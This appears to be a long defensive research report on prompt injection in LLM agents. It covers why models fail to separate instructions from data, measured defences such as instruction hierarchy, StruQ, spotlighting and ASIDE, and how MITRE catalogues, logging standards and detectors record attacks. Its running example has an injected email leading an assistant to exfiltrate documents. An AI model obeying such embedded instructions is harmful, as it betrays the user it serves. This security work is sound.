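Suppose the worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The software starts with separate pieces of text: the system prompt, the worker's request and the stranger's message, which arrives as the result of a tool call. It gives each piece a role, such as system, user or tool, and a *chat template* joins them into one string. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints the template for Meta's Llama 3 models. In it, special markers open the text, surround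 the name of each role and close each message. The string ends with the marker for the assistant's role, and the model continues from there.

Next, the software converts the string to tokens, and the model looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "send" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in the stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model has to infer from context whether a token is meant to be executed or only processed.

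Models combine information from different positions through an operation called *attention*. For each position, the model computes a weighted sum over the positions it can read, which in most language models are that position and those before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into a part from trusted text (T) and a part from untrusted text (U):

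$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$, $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position $c$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ is a table of numbers learned in training. Both parts use the same table. The model adds the two parts and passes the total to its next layer, which does the same. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. It produces the recipient's address in a tool call the same way it produces the words of a summary, one token at a time.

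### What a role marker does

Role markers go through the same computation. A marker is one or more tokens with their own embeddings, and it affects the answer only through learned weights. During training, developers reward the model for treating text after a "tool" marker as information, so the marker becomes evidence about how to treat that text. But nothing in the sum above sets the weight of the stranger's passage to zero, and other evidence can outweigh the marker.

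Wang and colleagues tested how much the marker affects a model's response. They wrote system prompts that told a model what advice it could give and when to refuse, then added a sentence lifting the restrictions. That sentence has authority in the system prompt but not in the user's message, so a model that respected roles would refuse less often when it was in the system prompt. Before extra training in ranking instructions, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After the training, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had apparently taught the model to react to such sentences wherever they appeared.

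The same researchers also found that a Llama model treated text as privileged partly because it was near the start of the input. In one test, putting a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

A text's style can also matter more than its role marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a token's role from a model's internal numbers. They trained them on identical web text inside different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning, the notes it writes for itself before answering. On average, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers,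 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words.

Such a classifier shows what information is present inside a model, but the model may not use that information. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the marker determines who the model treats as the speaker.

### How SQL injection differs

SQL injection, a much older attack than prompt injection, also makes software treat data as instructions. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a company's staff directory lets visitors search by surname. The developer has written a query that finds everyone with a given surname, and the software inserts whatever the visitor types. An attacker can type punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by their own command.

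The database's *parser*, which works out the structure of a query, then finds a command where the developer expected a name. It has parsed the query correctly, because the attacker's text is a command under SQL's grammar. The mistake was to build the query by joining strings.

*Parameterised queries*, also called prepared statements, fix this. The developer sends the database a template with an empty slot for the surname, and the visitor's text travels separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) explains that this replaces a single string that mixes control and data with separate arguments for each. The visitor's text can no longer change the structure of the query, so the database treats a command in the surname slot as a surname.

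Separating instructions from data has been compared to an earlier fix in the telephone network. Payphones once signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by producing the tone. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

Language models have no parser that could take a template from a developer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says they differ from SQL because natural language has no grammar that separates code from data, as SQL's does, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

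The difference affects detection as well as prevention. A database can log the statements it runs. In the staff directory, every legitimate search produces a statement with the same structure and a different surname. If an attacker adds a command, an investigator can read it in the log, and a rule can flag any statement whose structure differs from the developer's template. SQL injection into such a page is therefore both visible in the log and separable from legitimate searches.

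The mail assistant's log can contain the full input and output, but no statement in between. The nearest equivalent is the tool call, which ordinary software does parse. The call specifies the recipient and the attached documents but not the words in the context that led to it, and the model leaves no other record of which tokens it followed as instructions. An operator who runs the model could save the attention weights, but these are numbers for every pair of positions in every layer, and a large weight on the stranger's passage might only mean that the model was summarising it.

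### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Fixes for SQL injection and other older attacks, such as buffer overflows, enforce a difference in how the machine handles instructions and data. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag memory with its purpose. David C argues that a language model has no such difference to enforce, since there is "only ever 'next token'".

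On this view, every defence that trains a model to prefer its instructions, or marks the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be, and that developers should instead reduce its likelihood and impact. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after a decade in which websites adopted databases faster than they adopted the fix. The article warns of a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most applications.

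The argument is persuasive about guarantees but weaker as a prediction of how often models will fail. A system that only predicts next tokens could still learn to almost always predict the tokens of an assistant that ignores instructions from third parties. How close training can come to that is an empirical question.

Pant and colleagues try to turn the point about guarantees into a theorem. They first ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at a model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

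$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. They add that untrusted text enters the computation behind decisions such as tool calls, and that no finite amount of training can establish correct behaviour for the unlimited ways of encoding the same message. They conclude that no mechanism confined to the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention.

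This proves less than it may seem to. The overlap is obvious for the embeddings of single tokens, since "send" has the same embedding whoever writes it. But Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that there is also an overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account.

Pant and colleagues' security property also differs from the one a mail assistant needs. It requires a model's decisions about refusals and tools to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, not on how it is encoded. An assistant that obeyed every stranger's order, however encoded, would satisfy this property. The theorem does support David C's caution about guarantees, but Pant and colleagues list designs it doesn't cover: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on attention between them, and outside software that decides whether a tool call may proceed.

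### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the first formal measure. They treat a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task $s$, a piece of data $d$ and a *probe* $x$, a short question that has nothing to do with the task. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(g(s,\ x+d),\ g(s+x,\ d)\big)\big]$$

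The score is the difference, measured by $D$, between the model's outputs when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instruction, averaged over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs would score 0, because the position of the probe would make no difference.

Nobody can compute exactly how well a real model separates instructions from data, so a test called SEP estimates it with 9,160 examples. Each contains a task and a probe, which is an extra instruction unrelated to the task. In one example, the task is to say whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would hardly ever appear in an analysis of the statement, so if it turns up, the model has answered the probe. The test needs a distinctive word like this because the model produces no record of what it has treated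 as an instruction.

The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered in the data, among those it answers in the instruction. A model that answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and 60 of those 80 in the data, scores 20/80, or 25%. A second score, *utility*, is the share of all probes that the model answers in the instruction, here 80%.

| Model | Separation, no defence | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no defence | Utility, fine-tuned |
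|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 50.0% |

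Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, gave high separation between instructions and data but made the models worse at answering legitimate instructions. Larger or newer models in a family tended to separate the two less well than smaller or older ones. Zverev and colleagues suspect that more capable models do both the task they were given and the one embedded in the data.

The scores without a defence are a somewhat unfair measure of the models, because the test put the data in the user's message and developers train models to follow users' instructions. GPT-4's 95.3%, however, may be too high because GPT-4 helped to write the test. It still answered hundreds of probes despite instructions in its prompt to treat them as data.

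These models are now old. The 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) has the newest results on the same examples. It reports attack success, the share of probes in the data that the model follows, so lower is better. The tests also strengthened the probes with six known attack techniques and gave commercial models the data as a tool result, the role those models should trust least. GPT-5 followed 52.6% of the probes and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%, against 37.4% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but separation clearly hadn't come automatically with greater ability.

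The same commercial models were far better at resisting injected instructions to misuse an agent's tools. On AgentDojo, a test with simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. This is probably because the models have learned to resist instructions that look harmful more than instructions that come from the wrong source. That would protect the mail assistant better than the recruitment software, where the hidden instruction is only to give a good score.

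### Attempts to restore the separation

#### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language model to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. It proposes training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI's current order, from most to least privileged, is system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes down the order, keeping at each level only the responses that satisfy that level's instructions. If none would remain, it skips that level.

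They trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while another model searched for messages that would make it fail. Robustness, the share of cases in which the model kept to the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still gave way in about one case in eight. Earlier, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) had found in *Control Illusion* that six leading models failed to rank instructions consistently even in simple conflicts over formatting.

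Even if the mail assistant obeyed the rule perfectly, an attack might still succeed, because the rule only resolves conflicts. The assistant's system prompt tells it to deal with routine requests. If neither that prompt nor the worker's request forbids sending documents to outsiders, the assistant could send them without violating instructions at any level. Developers also fix the role labels in training, and models learn fewer than five levels, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). A stranger's email and a message from the worker's manager would both arrive as tool results, at the same level.

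#### Structured queries

Chen and colleagues modelled StruQ on SQL prepared statements. An application passes the prompt and the data separately to a front end, which joins them with reserved markers and removes any copies of those markers from the data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples in which the data contains stray instructions and the correct answer ignores them.

In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, no hand-written attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases. Attacks optimised by computer for each example succeeded much more often. The strongest kind, which needs access to the model's internals, still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues call the system "not yet fully secure".

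StruQ enforces a boundary between instructions and data in its front end, where ordinary code prevents an attacker from writing a genuine marker. The model behind it has only learned what the markers mean, whereas a database doesn't need training to treat the contents of the surname slot as a surname.

Such learning can go wrong. *SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to the injected one. Its training examples always had the injection at the end of the data, and the defence worked better against injections there than at the start. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was sometimes the user's. The share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

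Their own version, Meta-SecAlign, varies the position and takes its example answers from the model itself. It completed 84.5% of the tasks and reduced attack success on the SEP examples from 99.7% without a defence to 4.0%. On a separate set of examples, optimised attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

#### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes the untrusted text without changing the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tested three versions: putting symbols around the text, replacing every space with a special character, and encoding the whole text in a standard format. In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the changed text.

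Three ways of marking the text were tested on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a certain keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols around the text cut the attack success rate by about half. Inserting a character between words reduced it from around 50% to 3.1% in a summarising task. Encoding the text reduced it to 0.0%, but also made the model worse at reading the text. The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so these results are probably close to the best the defences can achieve.

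Hines and colleagues describe the characters that spotlighting inserts as a continuous signal of where the text came from. But Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that spotlighting worked primarily because these characters broke up the tokens of the injected instructions, which made the model less likely to act on them. If so, spotlighting disrupts the injected instructions more than it labels their source, and it too reduces the risk without eliminating it.

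#### Different embeddings for data

ASIDE changes the model's architecture. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. As a result, "send" in an email has a different representation from "send" in the system prompt, starting at the first layer. No text in the email can undo the rotation, because the software applies it to everything labeled as data.

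Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with and without the rotation, on examples that contained no attacks. The versions without the rotation had markers around the data and a prompt that explained the markers. The rotation raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. It also lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another.

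ASIDE tested whether the embeddings were responsible for the model's resistance to injections by giving the injected tokens ordinary instruction embeddings and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often.

Classifiers could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from ASIDE's first layer. This weakens Pant and colleagues' assumption that trusted and untrusted text must overlap inside a model. Yet some attacks still worked, so a model can encode the distinction perfectly and still fail to act on it. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges, while an agent goes through many.

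*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the remaining challenge as making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative". The four methods make a model less likely to follow instructions in data, sometimes much less likely, but none prevents it with the certainty of a parameterised query.

### The application still knows where each text came from

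All four methods require the software to know which text is untrusted before it joins the pieces, so that it can apply a role, a marker or a rotation. The software usually does know, though David C's argument can make this easy to overlook. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that the sender, subject and body of an email are untrusted by definition, because of how they reached the prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that an agent knows how far to trust each input, and consider this true in most cases where the untrusted parts are external content.

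So when instructions and data share one input, nothing forces the model to treat text according to its origin, but the software can still record that origin. When the mail assistant's software copies the stranger's message into the context, it could log where the passage begins and ends, which message it came from and who sent it.

Such a log would have gaps. A forwarded email may contain several people's words under one sender's name. When the model summarises the stranger's message, the summary counts as the model's own text unless the system carries the label forward to what the model does next. The log would also show only that the stranger's passage was in the context when the assistant sent the documents. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events, and that a detector trained on one doesn't necessarily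 reveal the other.

### Some data should be obeyed

Perfect separation would also make the assistant less useful. Suppose the worker forwards a colleague's email and asks the assistant to do the tasks listed in it. The tasks are in the data, and the worker wants the assistant to do them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) holds that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the same email contains no instruction in one context but in another amounts to a directive to share project details, which the system prompt forbids.

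The opposite mistake can happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to summarise some emails and ignore any requests in them. In one email, Daniel invited the reader to a team event and asked them to confirm receipt. The model sent the confirmation, though Daniel was writing to a person. Hines and colleagues call this "accidental" injection.

Even if a model recorded which tokens it had obeyed, the record would look the same for the colleague's tasks, Daniel's request and the stranger's order, because in all three the assistant acted on words in an email. To tell them apart, a defender would also need to know what the worker had authorised.

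Some attacks would leave no trace in such a record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions, for example by changing the details it puts into a tool call, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. An invoice with a false account number contains no instructions, but an assistant that pays invoices may still send money to that account.

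## Which records do ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and logging standards assign to prompt injection?

A model doesn't record which parts of its input it followed, so defenders must rely on logs from other software. For attacks on LSASS, ATT&CK identifies those logs down to the event number. Three of MITRE's catalogues now include prompt injection, but their entries give defenders much less detail about which logs to use.

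### The ATLAS entry

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE divides LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) into three sub-techniques:

| Form | How the text reaches the model | Systems affected | Maturity | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (AML.T0051.000) | The attacker enters it as a user | Generative and agentic AI | Realized | October 2023 |
| Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | The model takes it in from another source, such as a website or database | Generative and agentic AI | Demonstrated | October 2023 |
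| Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | A user action or an event in the victim's environment activates it | Agentic AI | Demonstrated | November 2025 |

"Realized" means attackers have used the technique in a real incident. "Demonstrated" means somebody has shown it working on a realistic system, for example in an authorised test. The lower rating for indirect injection matters because people who write detections prefer to start from the logs of real break-ins, which demonstrations don't supply.

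Apart from its description, the entry for AML.T0051 contains identifiers, dates, the kinds of system affected and the maturity rating. It lists no log, sensor or analytic. It links to the tactic Execution, which MITRE defines as an attempt to run malicious code. In ATT&CK, that tactic often leaves a record that a defender can look for, such as the event 1 that Sysmon logs when a new program starts on Windows. But a prompt injection need not run any code, and in the recruitment example the model only writes a score.

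Some ATLAS entries refer to a matching technique in ATT&CK. For instance, the phishing entry refers to T1566, so a defender can use ATT&CK's detection strategy for that technique. The prompt injection entry, AML.T0051, has no such reference. MITRE published this ATLAS release before ATT&CK had its own entries for prompt injection, so a later release may well add one.

Other ATLAS entries show how a log could miss part of an attack. MITRE notes under LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) that attackers can put instructions in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. A log that saves only the text of each message would not contain them. Under AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which MITRE revised in July 2026, an agent can also trigger an installed application by opening a special link, even if that application isn't one of the agent's tools. A log of tool calls might show the link but not what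 the application did.

MITRE's D3FEND page for *LLM Prompt Injection* lists no artifacts, and neither do its entries for the indirect and triggered forms. A note on the page says there are none "(yet)" and invites contributions, which suggests the work is unfinished. Somebody could easily link the technique to emails or documents. Defenders would then know where to look, but the link would not help them distinguish injections from harmless emails, which are the same kind of artifact.

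### Logging and guardrails as mitigations

ATLAS includes a mitigation called AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models and, for agents, intermediate steps such as tool use. An investigator would want all of these records, but the mitigation doesn't describe what to look for in them, as an ATT&CK analytic does.

ATLAS comes closer to describing a detection in its entry for guardrails (AML.M0020). MITRE defines these as controls that evaluate prompts, retrieved content, model outputs and agent actions before the system accepts them. They range from simple filters and permission checks to classifiers and other language models. For the mail assistant, one guardrail could check the stranger's message before it enters the context, and another could check the tool call before the software runs it.

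MITRE recommends logging the guardrails' decisions. The entry with this recommendation gives the wrong identifier for the logging mitigation, AML.M0021, which belongs to a mitigation on guidelines for models. A human reader will notice the error, but software that follows identifiers would reach the wrong entry.

Sysmon's event 10 records that one process opened another, which is a fact about the system. A log of guardrail decisions can have similar fixed fields for time, type and result, but an "injection detected" entry records a classifier's judgement about some text, which may be wrong. A rule that raises an alert on every such entry repeats the classifier's errors, so the log's format doesn't make injections easier to separate from benign text.

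The decisions are still worth keeping. UMBRASEC, an anonymous security site, compares them to alerts from an intrusion detection system and advises logging every block, flag or rewrite, even when the request goes ahead. An analyst could then connect a weak warning about an incoming message with an unusual email sent a minute later.

UMBRASEC also suggests a *canary token*, a unique and meaningless marker that the developer puts in the system prompt. If the marker appears in the model's output, the system prompt has leaked. UMBRASEC expects almost no false positives, which is plausible because an ordinary answer has no reason to contain the marker, so this record is about as separable as a record can be. However, it only reveals theft of the system prompt, so it would not reveal the theft of the worker's documents, which are what the stranger wants.

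More logging can also give attackers a way to waste reviewers' time. In its entry on spamming AI systems with chaff data (AML.T0046), MITRE warns that attackers may do this by making agents produce large numbers of minor auditable events or of actions that need human approval. MITRE rates this technique as feasible, its lowest maturity level.

MITRE may eventually learn more about useful records from *threat emulation*, in which defenders imitate an attack on their own systems. In a project update, MITRE (2026) reports that the first scenarios for AI systems included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets defenders choose which model to test, and the team plans to connect it to Caldera, MITRE's emulation software. A company that ran such a scenario could compare its logs with those from a normal day to see which records change on its own system, though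 only for the attacks in the scenario.

### What ATT&CK added in 2026

#### Invisible text in version 19

ATT&CK already mentioned prompt injection in version 19, released in April 2026, under a technique for hiding content with invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, reserves some numbers for private use, and software usually shows a blank when no font defines them. According to the entry, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, attackers may use invisible characters to place prompt injections in emails or documents.

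This is one of the easier cases to detect. The characters are invisible on the worker's screen, but the stored message contains them, and a rule can search for their Unicode code points without interpreting any language. Long runs of private-use characters are rare in business mail. Some invisible characters have ordinary uses, such as in emoji and Persian text, so a rule that matched all of them would raise false alarms.

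Such a rule resembles the LSASS analytic because it matches a precise value that honest senders seldom produce. But it detects that text is hidden, not that it contains an injection, so it would miss the stranger's passage in the running example if that passage were in plain sight.

#### New techniques and old data components in version 20

MITRE released ATT&CK version 20 on October 13, 2026. Its release notes mention both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, apparently to distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents among the additions.

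An attack on the mail assistant could involve both. The stranger's message is a prompt injection, and the outgoing email with the worker's documents is theft of information through an agent. With separate entries, a defender can detect the theft without finding the message that caused it.

The release notes also list changes to the data components, the kinds of event that ATT&CK's analytics use. For company systems, MITRE revised 13 components and made small corrections to 20 more, but added none. Any analytic for prompt injection therefore has to use a kind of event that ATT&CK included before it added the technique.

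Application Log Content, one of the 13 components that MITRE revised, is the most obvious candidate for prompt logs. It covers what applications write to their own logs, such as a mail server's log or a web server's error messages, so a log of prompts would fit. MITRE can add log sources to existing components, so ATT&CK may cover AI logs even without a new component. But it has no specific kind of event for an instruction arriving from an untrusted source, though it has one for a process opening another process.

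Another AI-related ATT&CK technique, T1588.007, covers attackers who obtain AI tools for their own use. Glexia, a security company that publishes an annotated copy of ATT&CK, points out that the technique's detection strategy, DET0842, is a placeholder with no official detection text. It advises companies to work on their gaps in visibility instead of claiming to cover the technique. The missing text is understandable, because attackers obtain the tools where the victim has no sensors.

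### Rules and labels that defenders use

Security companies have written their own detections without waiting for MITRE. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, publishes a rule labeled AML.T0051. The rule searches logs of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between AI applications and their tools, for stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. When it finds one, it includes the text in the alert and adds 50 points to the risk score of the machine involved.

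If the mail assistant fetched its messages through MCP, the stranger's text would pass through this log, and the rule could detect it before the assistant sent anything. An analyst would also see the suspicious words, which would help them judge whether the alert is real. But the rule can only detect injections that contain the phrases, and it could also flag harmless text, such as a newsletter about AI security that quotes one as an example. One of the rule's references is an article from the security company Tenable on using prompt injection for defense, such as recording which tools a model calls.

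Splunk reports that the rule passes its unit and integration tests, which run it on a prepared log. The tests show that the rule works on that log, but they don't measure how many attacks it would miss or how often it would fire on normal traffic.

Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, uses ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary. Its *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* explains that the labels show an analyst who has never seen a particular alert which stage of an attack it belongs to. Expel's August 2026 rule is to choose labels based on observed behaviour rather than suspected intent.

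The rule is sensible but awkward to apply to AML.T0051. Dumping LSASS memory is the same behaviour whether an intruder or an administrator does it, so an analyst can apply the label before knowing who was responsible. MITRE's description of prompt injection, however, includes an adversary, a malicious prompt and an effect that nobody on the victim's side intended. Without the adversary, the description would also fit Daniel's team invitation, which led an assistant to send a confirmation its user had not wanted.

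Suppose an alert fires because the mail assistant has sent documents to an unfamiliar address. Under Expel's rule, the analyst would label this as a tool call or a data transfer, since that is what the log shows. The analyst could label it as prompt injection only after somebody found the stranger's passage and connected it with the email. A company that counts its AML.T0051 alerts would therefore undercount attacks it noticed only through their consequences.

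Expel also warns that detections in a single domain tend to catch the middle of an attack and miss its setup and outcome. The mail assistant's incoming message, tool call and outgoing message may well be in three different logs, so an analyst needs an identifier that connects them.

### What AI logs record

#### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give the same names to the same information, so that one query can search the logs of different models. An application records each operation, such as a request to a model or the use of a tool, as a *span*, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The main fields for this purpose, in the form the conventions had in late 2025, were:

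| Field | What it contains | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The kind of operation, such as a chat request or the use of a tool | Yes |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model that the application asked for | Yes |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | The length of the input and the answer | Yes |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | Why the model stopped, for example because it wrote a tool call | Yes |
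| gen_ai.conversation.id | An identifier that connects operations in one conversation | Yes, if available |
| gen_ai.tool.name and gen_ai.tool.call.id | Which tool the model called, and an identifier for the call | Yes, if available |
| gen_ai.system_instructions | The system prompt | No |
| gen_ai.input.messages and output.messages | The text that the model read and wrote | No |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments and result | What the model asked the tool to do, and what came back | No |

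By default, the mail assistant's log would show that the model read some text and called the tool that sends mail, but it would not include the stranger's passage or the recipient's address. The supplier's honest request for a signed form would leave almost the same record, apart from times, identifiers and token counts.

An operator who turns on the content fields gets a much better record. It keeps the messages separate and gives each one a role, so the stranger's email appears as a tool result and not as the worker's request. The log preserves this distinction even though the model may act on the email as if the worker had written it. But a role doesn't identify an author, and the conventions had no standard field for who wrote a passage or how far the operator trusts that person.

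The conventions were still in development in 2025, and applications don't have to follow them. UMBRASEC warns that AI applications have no common log format yet, so a defender has to adapt the field names in any published rule.

#### Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, has an audit log with more information about what the assistant read. UMBRASEC notes that Copilot's interactions appear in the audit log of Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, and advises companies to check what they actually collect. As Microsoft documented the format in 2025, a record of an interaction included:

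- the user, the time and the application in which the user opened Copilot (the field AppHost);
- an identifier for the conversation (ThreadId) and for each message in it (Messages), with a mark for messages that are prompts and a flag for suspected jailbreaks (JailbreakDetected);
- the files, emails and other items that Copilot drew on (AccessedResources), with details such as their names and sensitivity labels;
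- a flag on each of those items for a suspected indirect injection (XPIADetected);
- any plugins that Copilot used (AISystemPlugin).

The list of items is useful to an investigator. A similar log for the mail assistant would show that it had read the stranger's message shortly before it sent the documents. But the log would also show every other message the assistant had read, and the investigator could not tell from it which one caused the email.

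The injection flag is the closest any of these formats comes to a dedicated record of prompt injection, and it identifies the item that contains the suspicious text. Like the guardrail decisions, it records a detector's judgement, so its value depends on how often that detector is right.

The audit record does not include the text of prompts and answers, which Microsoft stores separately. Even with the text, an analyst may not be able to tell what a user intended. In a playbook on detecting prompt abuse with its security tools, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a list of all the salaries in a file. A payroll manager might make the same request in the same words. In another of its examples, Google's Gemini read a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions while answering a harmless question. The user's prompt gives no sign of the attack, and looking up a calendar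 is ordinary behaviour for an assistant.

#### The cost of storing content

Most of the evidence of an injection is in the content, which is also the most sensitive part of the log. A complete record of the mail assistant's context would contain the worker's correspondence, including other people's personal details, contracts and perhaps passwords. Copying it into a central log lets the security team, and anyone who breaks into the log, read mail that was previously in one person's account. MITRE notes under AML.T0063 that attackers may also find model outputs in logs and use them to look for weaknesses.

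Logging the content also takes more storage, since an agent may resend much of the same context to the model at each step. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow an application to store the content separately and put only a reference in the log. The operator can then restrict access to the content, delete it sooner than the log, and let analysts open an item only when investigating an alert. This protects privacy better, but a rule that searches for suspicious text still needs access to all the content.

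An operator may not need to store a second copy of each email. If the log contains the identifier of each message, an investigator can retrieve the original from the mail server, unless somebody has deleted it. This works less well for web pages, because an attacker can change a page after the agent has read it.

### The mail assistant's records

The table below assumes that the mail assistant's operator keeps every kind of record that could help. Its last row has information that the standard formats don't include. However, AML.M0030, an ATLAS mitigation that restricts tools when untrusted data is in the context, would need similar information.

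| Record | What it makes visible | Could it separate an injection from ordinary mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server's log of incoming messages | Sender, recipient and time | Rarely. A first message from a stranger is a weak clue. |
| Stored original of the message | The stranger's full text, including invisible characters | Yes for some hidden text. Otherwise somebody or something has to judge the wording. |
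| OpenTelemetry span without content | The model, the length of the text, and the name and time of each tool call | Hardly. It mainly helps to connect other records. |
| OpenTelemetry span with content | Everything the model read and wrote, with a role for each message | Sometimes, if a detector can recognise the passage. The role doesn't identify the author. |
| Audit record of items read | Which messages the assistant used before it acted | Not alone. It narrows an investigation to a few messages. |
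| Guardrail decision or injection flag | A detector's judgement about a message or an action | As well as the detector can, and no better. |
| Canary token in the output | A leak of the system prompt | Yes for that leak, but not for the theft of documents. |
| Tool call with its arguments | The recipient and the attached documents, before the mail leaves | Often, if the recipient or the documents are unusual for this worker. |
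| Mail server's log of outgoing messages | The recipient and time of the email | Sometimes, for an unusual recipient, but usually too late to stop the email. |
| Origin of each passage in the context | Who wrote the text that the assistant read | Potentially, if the operator also knows what each author may ask for. |

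## Can a detector find the injection in the prompt or inside the model?

A detector can look for an injection in the text itself or in the numbers the model computes while reading the text. Researchers have reported near-perfect scores for both approaches, but in 2026 several of these detectors did much worse in tests that resembled an agent's work.

### Three ways to judge the text

Most text detectors are *classifiers*, small language models that give each text a score between 0 and 1. Developers train them on examples labeled "injected" or "harmless". The operator chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and treats any text with a higher score as an injection.

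In the running example, if the stranger's message scored too high, the software could drop it or ask the worker what to do. A classifier is easy to add to an existing system because it leaves the assistant's model unchanged, whereas teaching a model to rank instructions by source requires more training. But most classifiers receive only the message, without the worker's request to the assistant.

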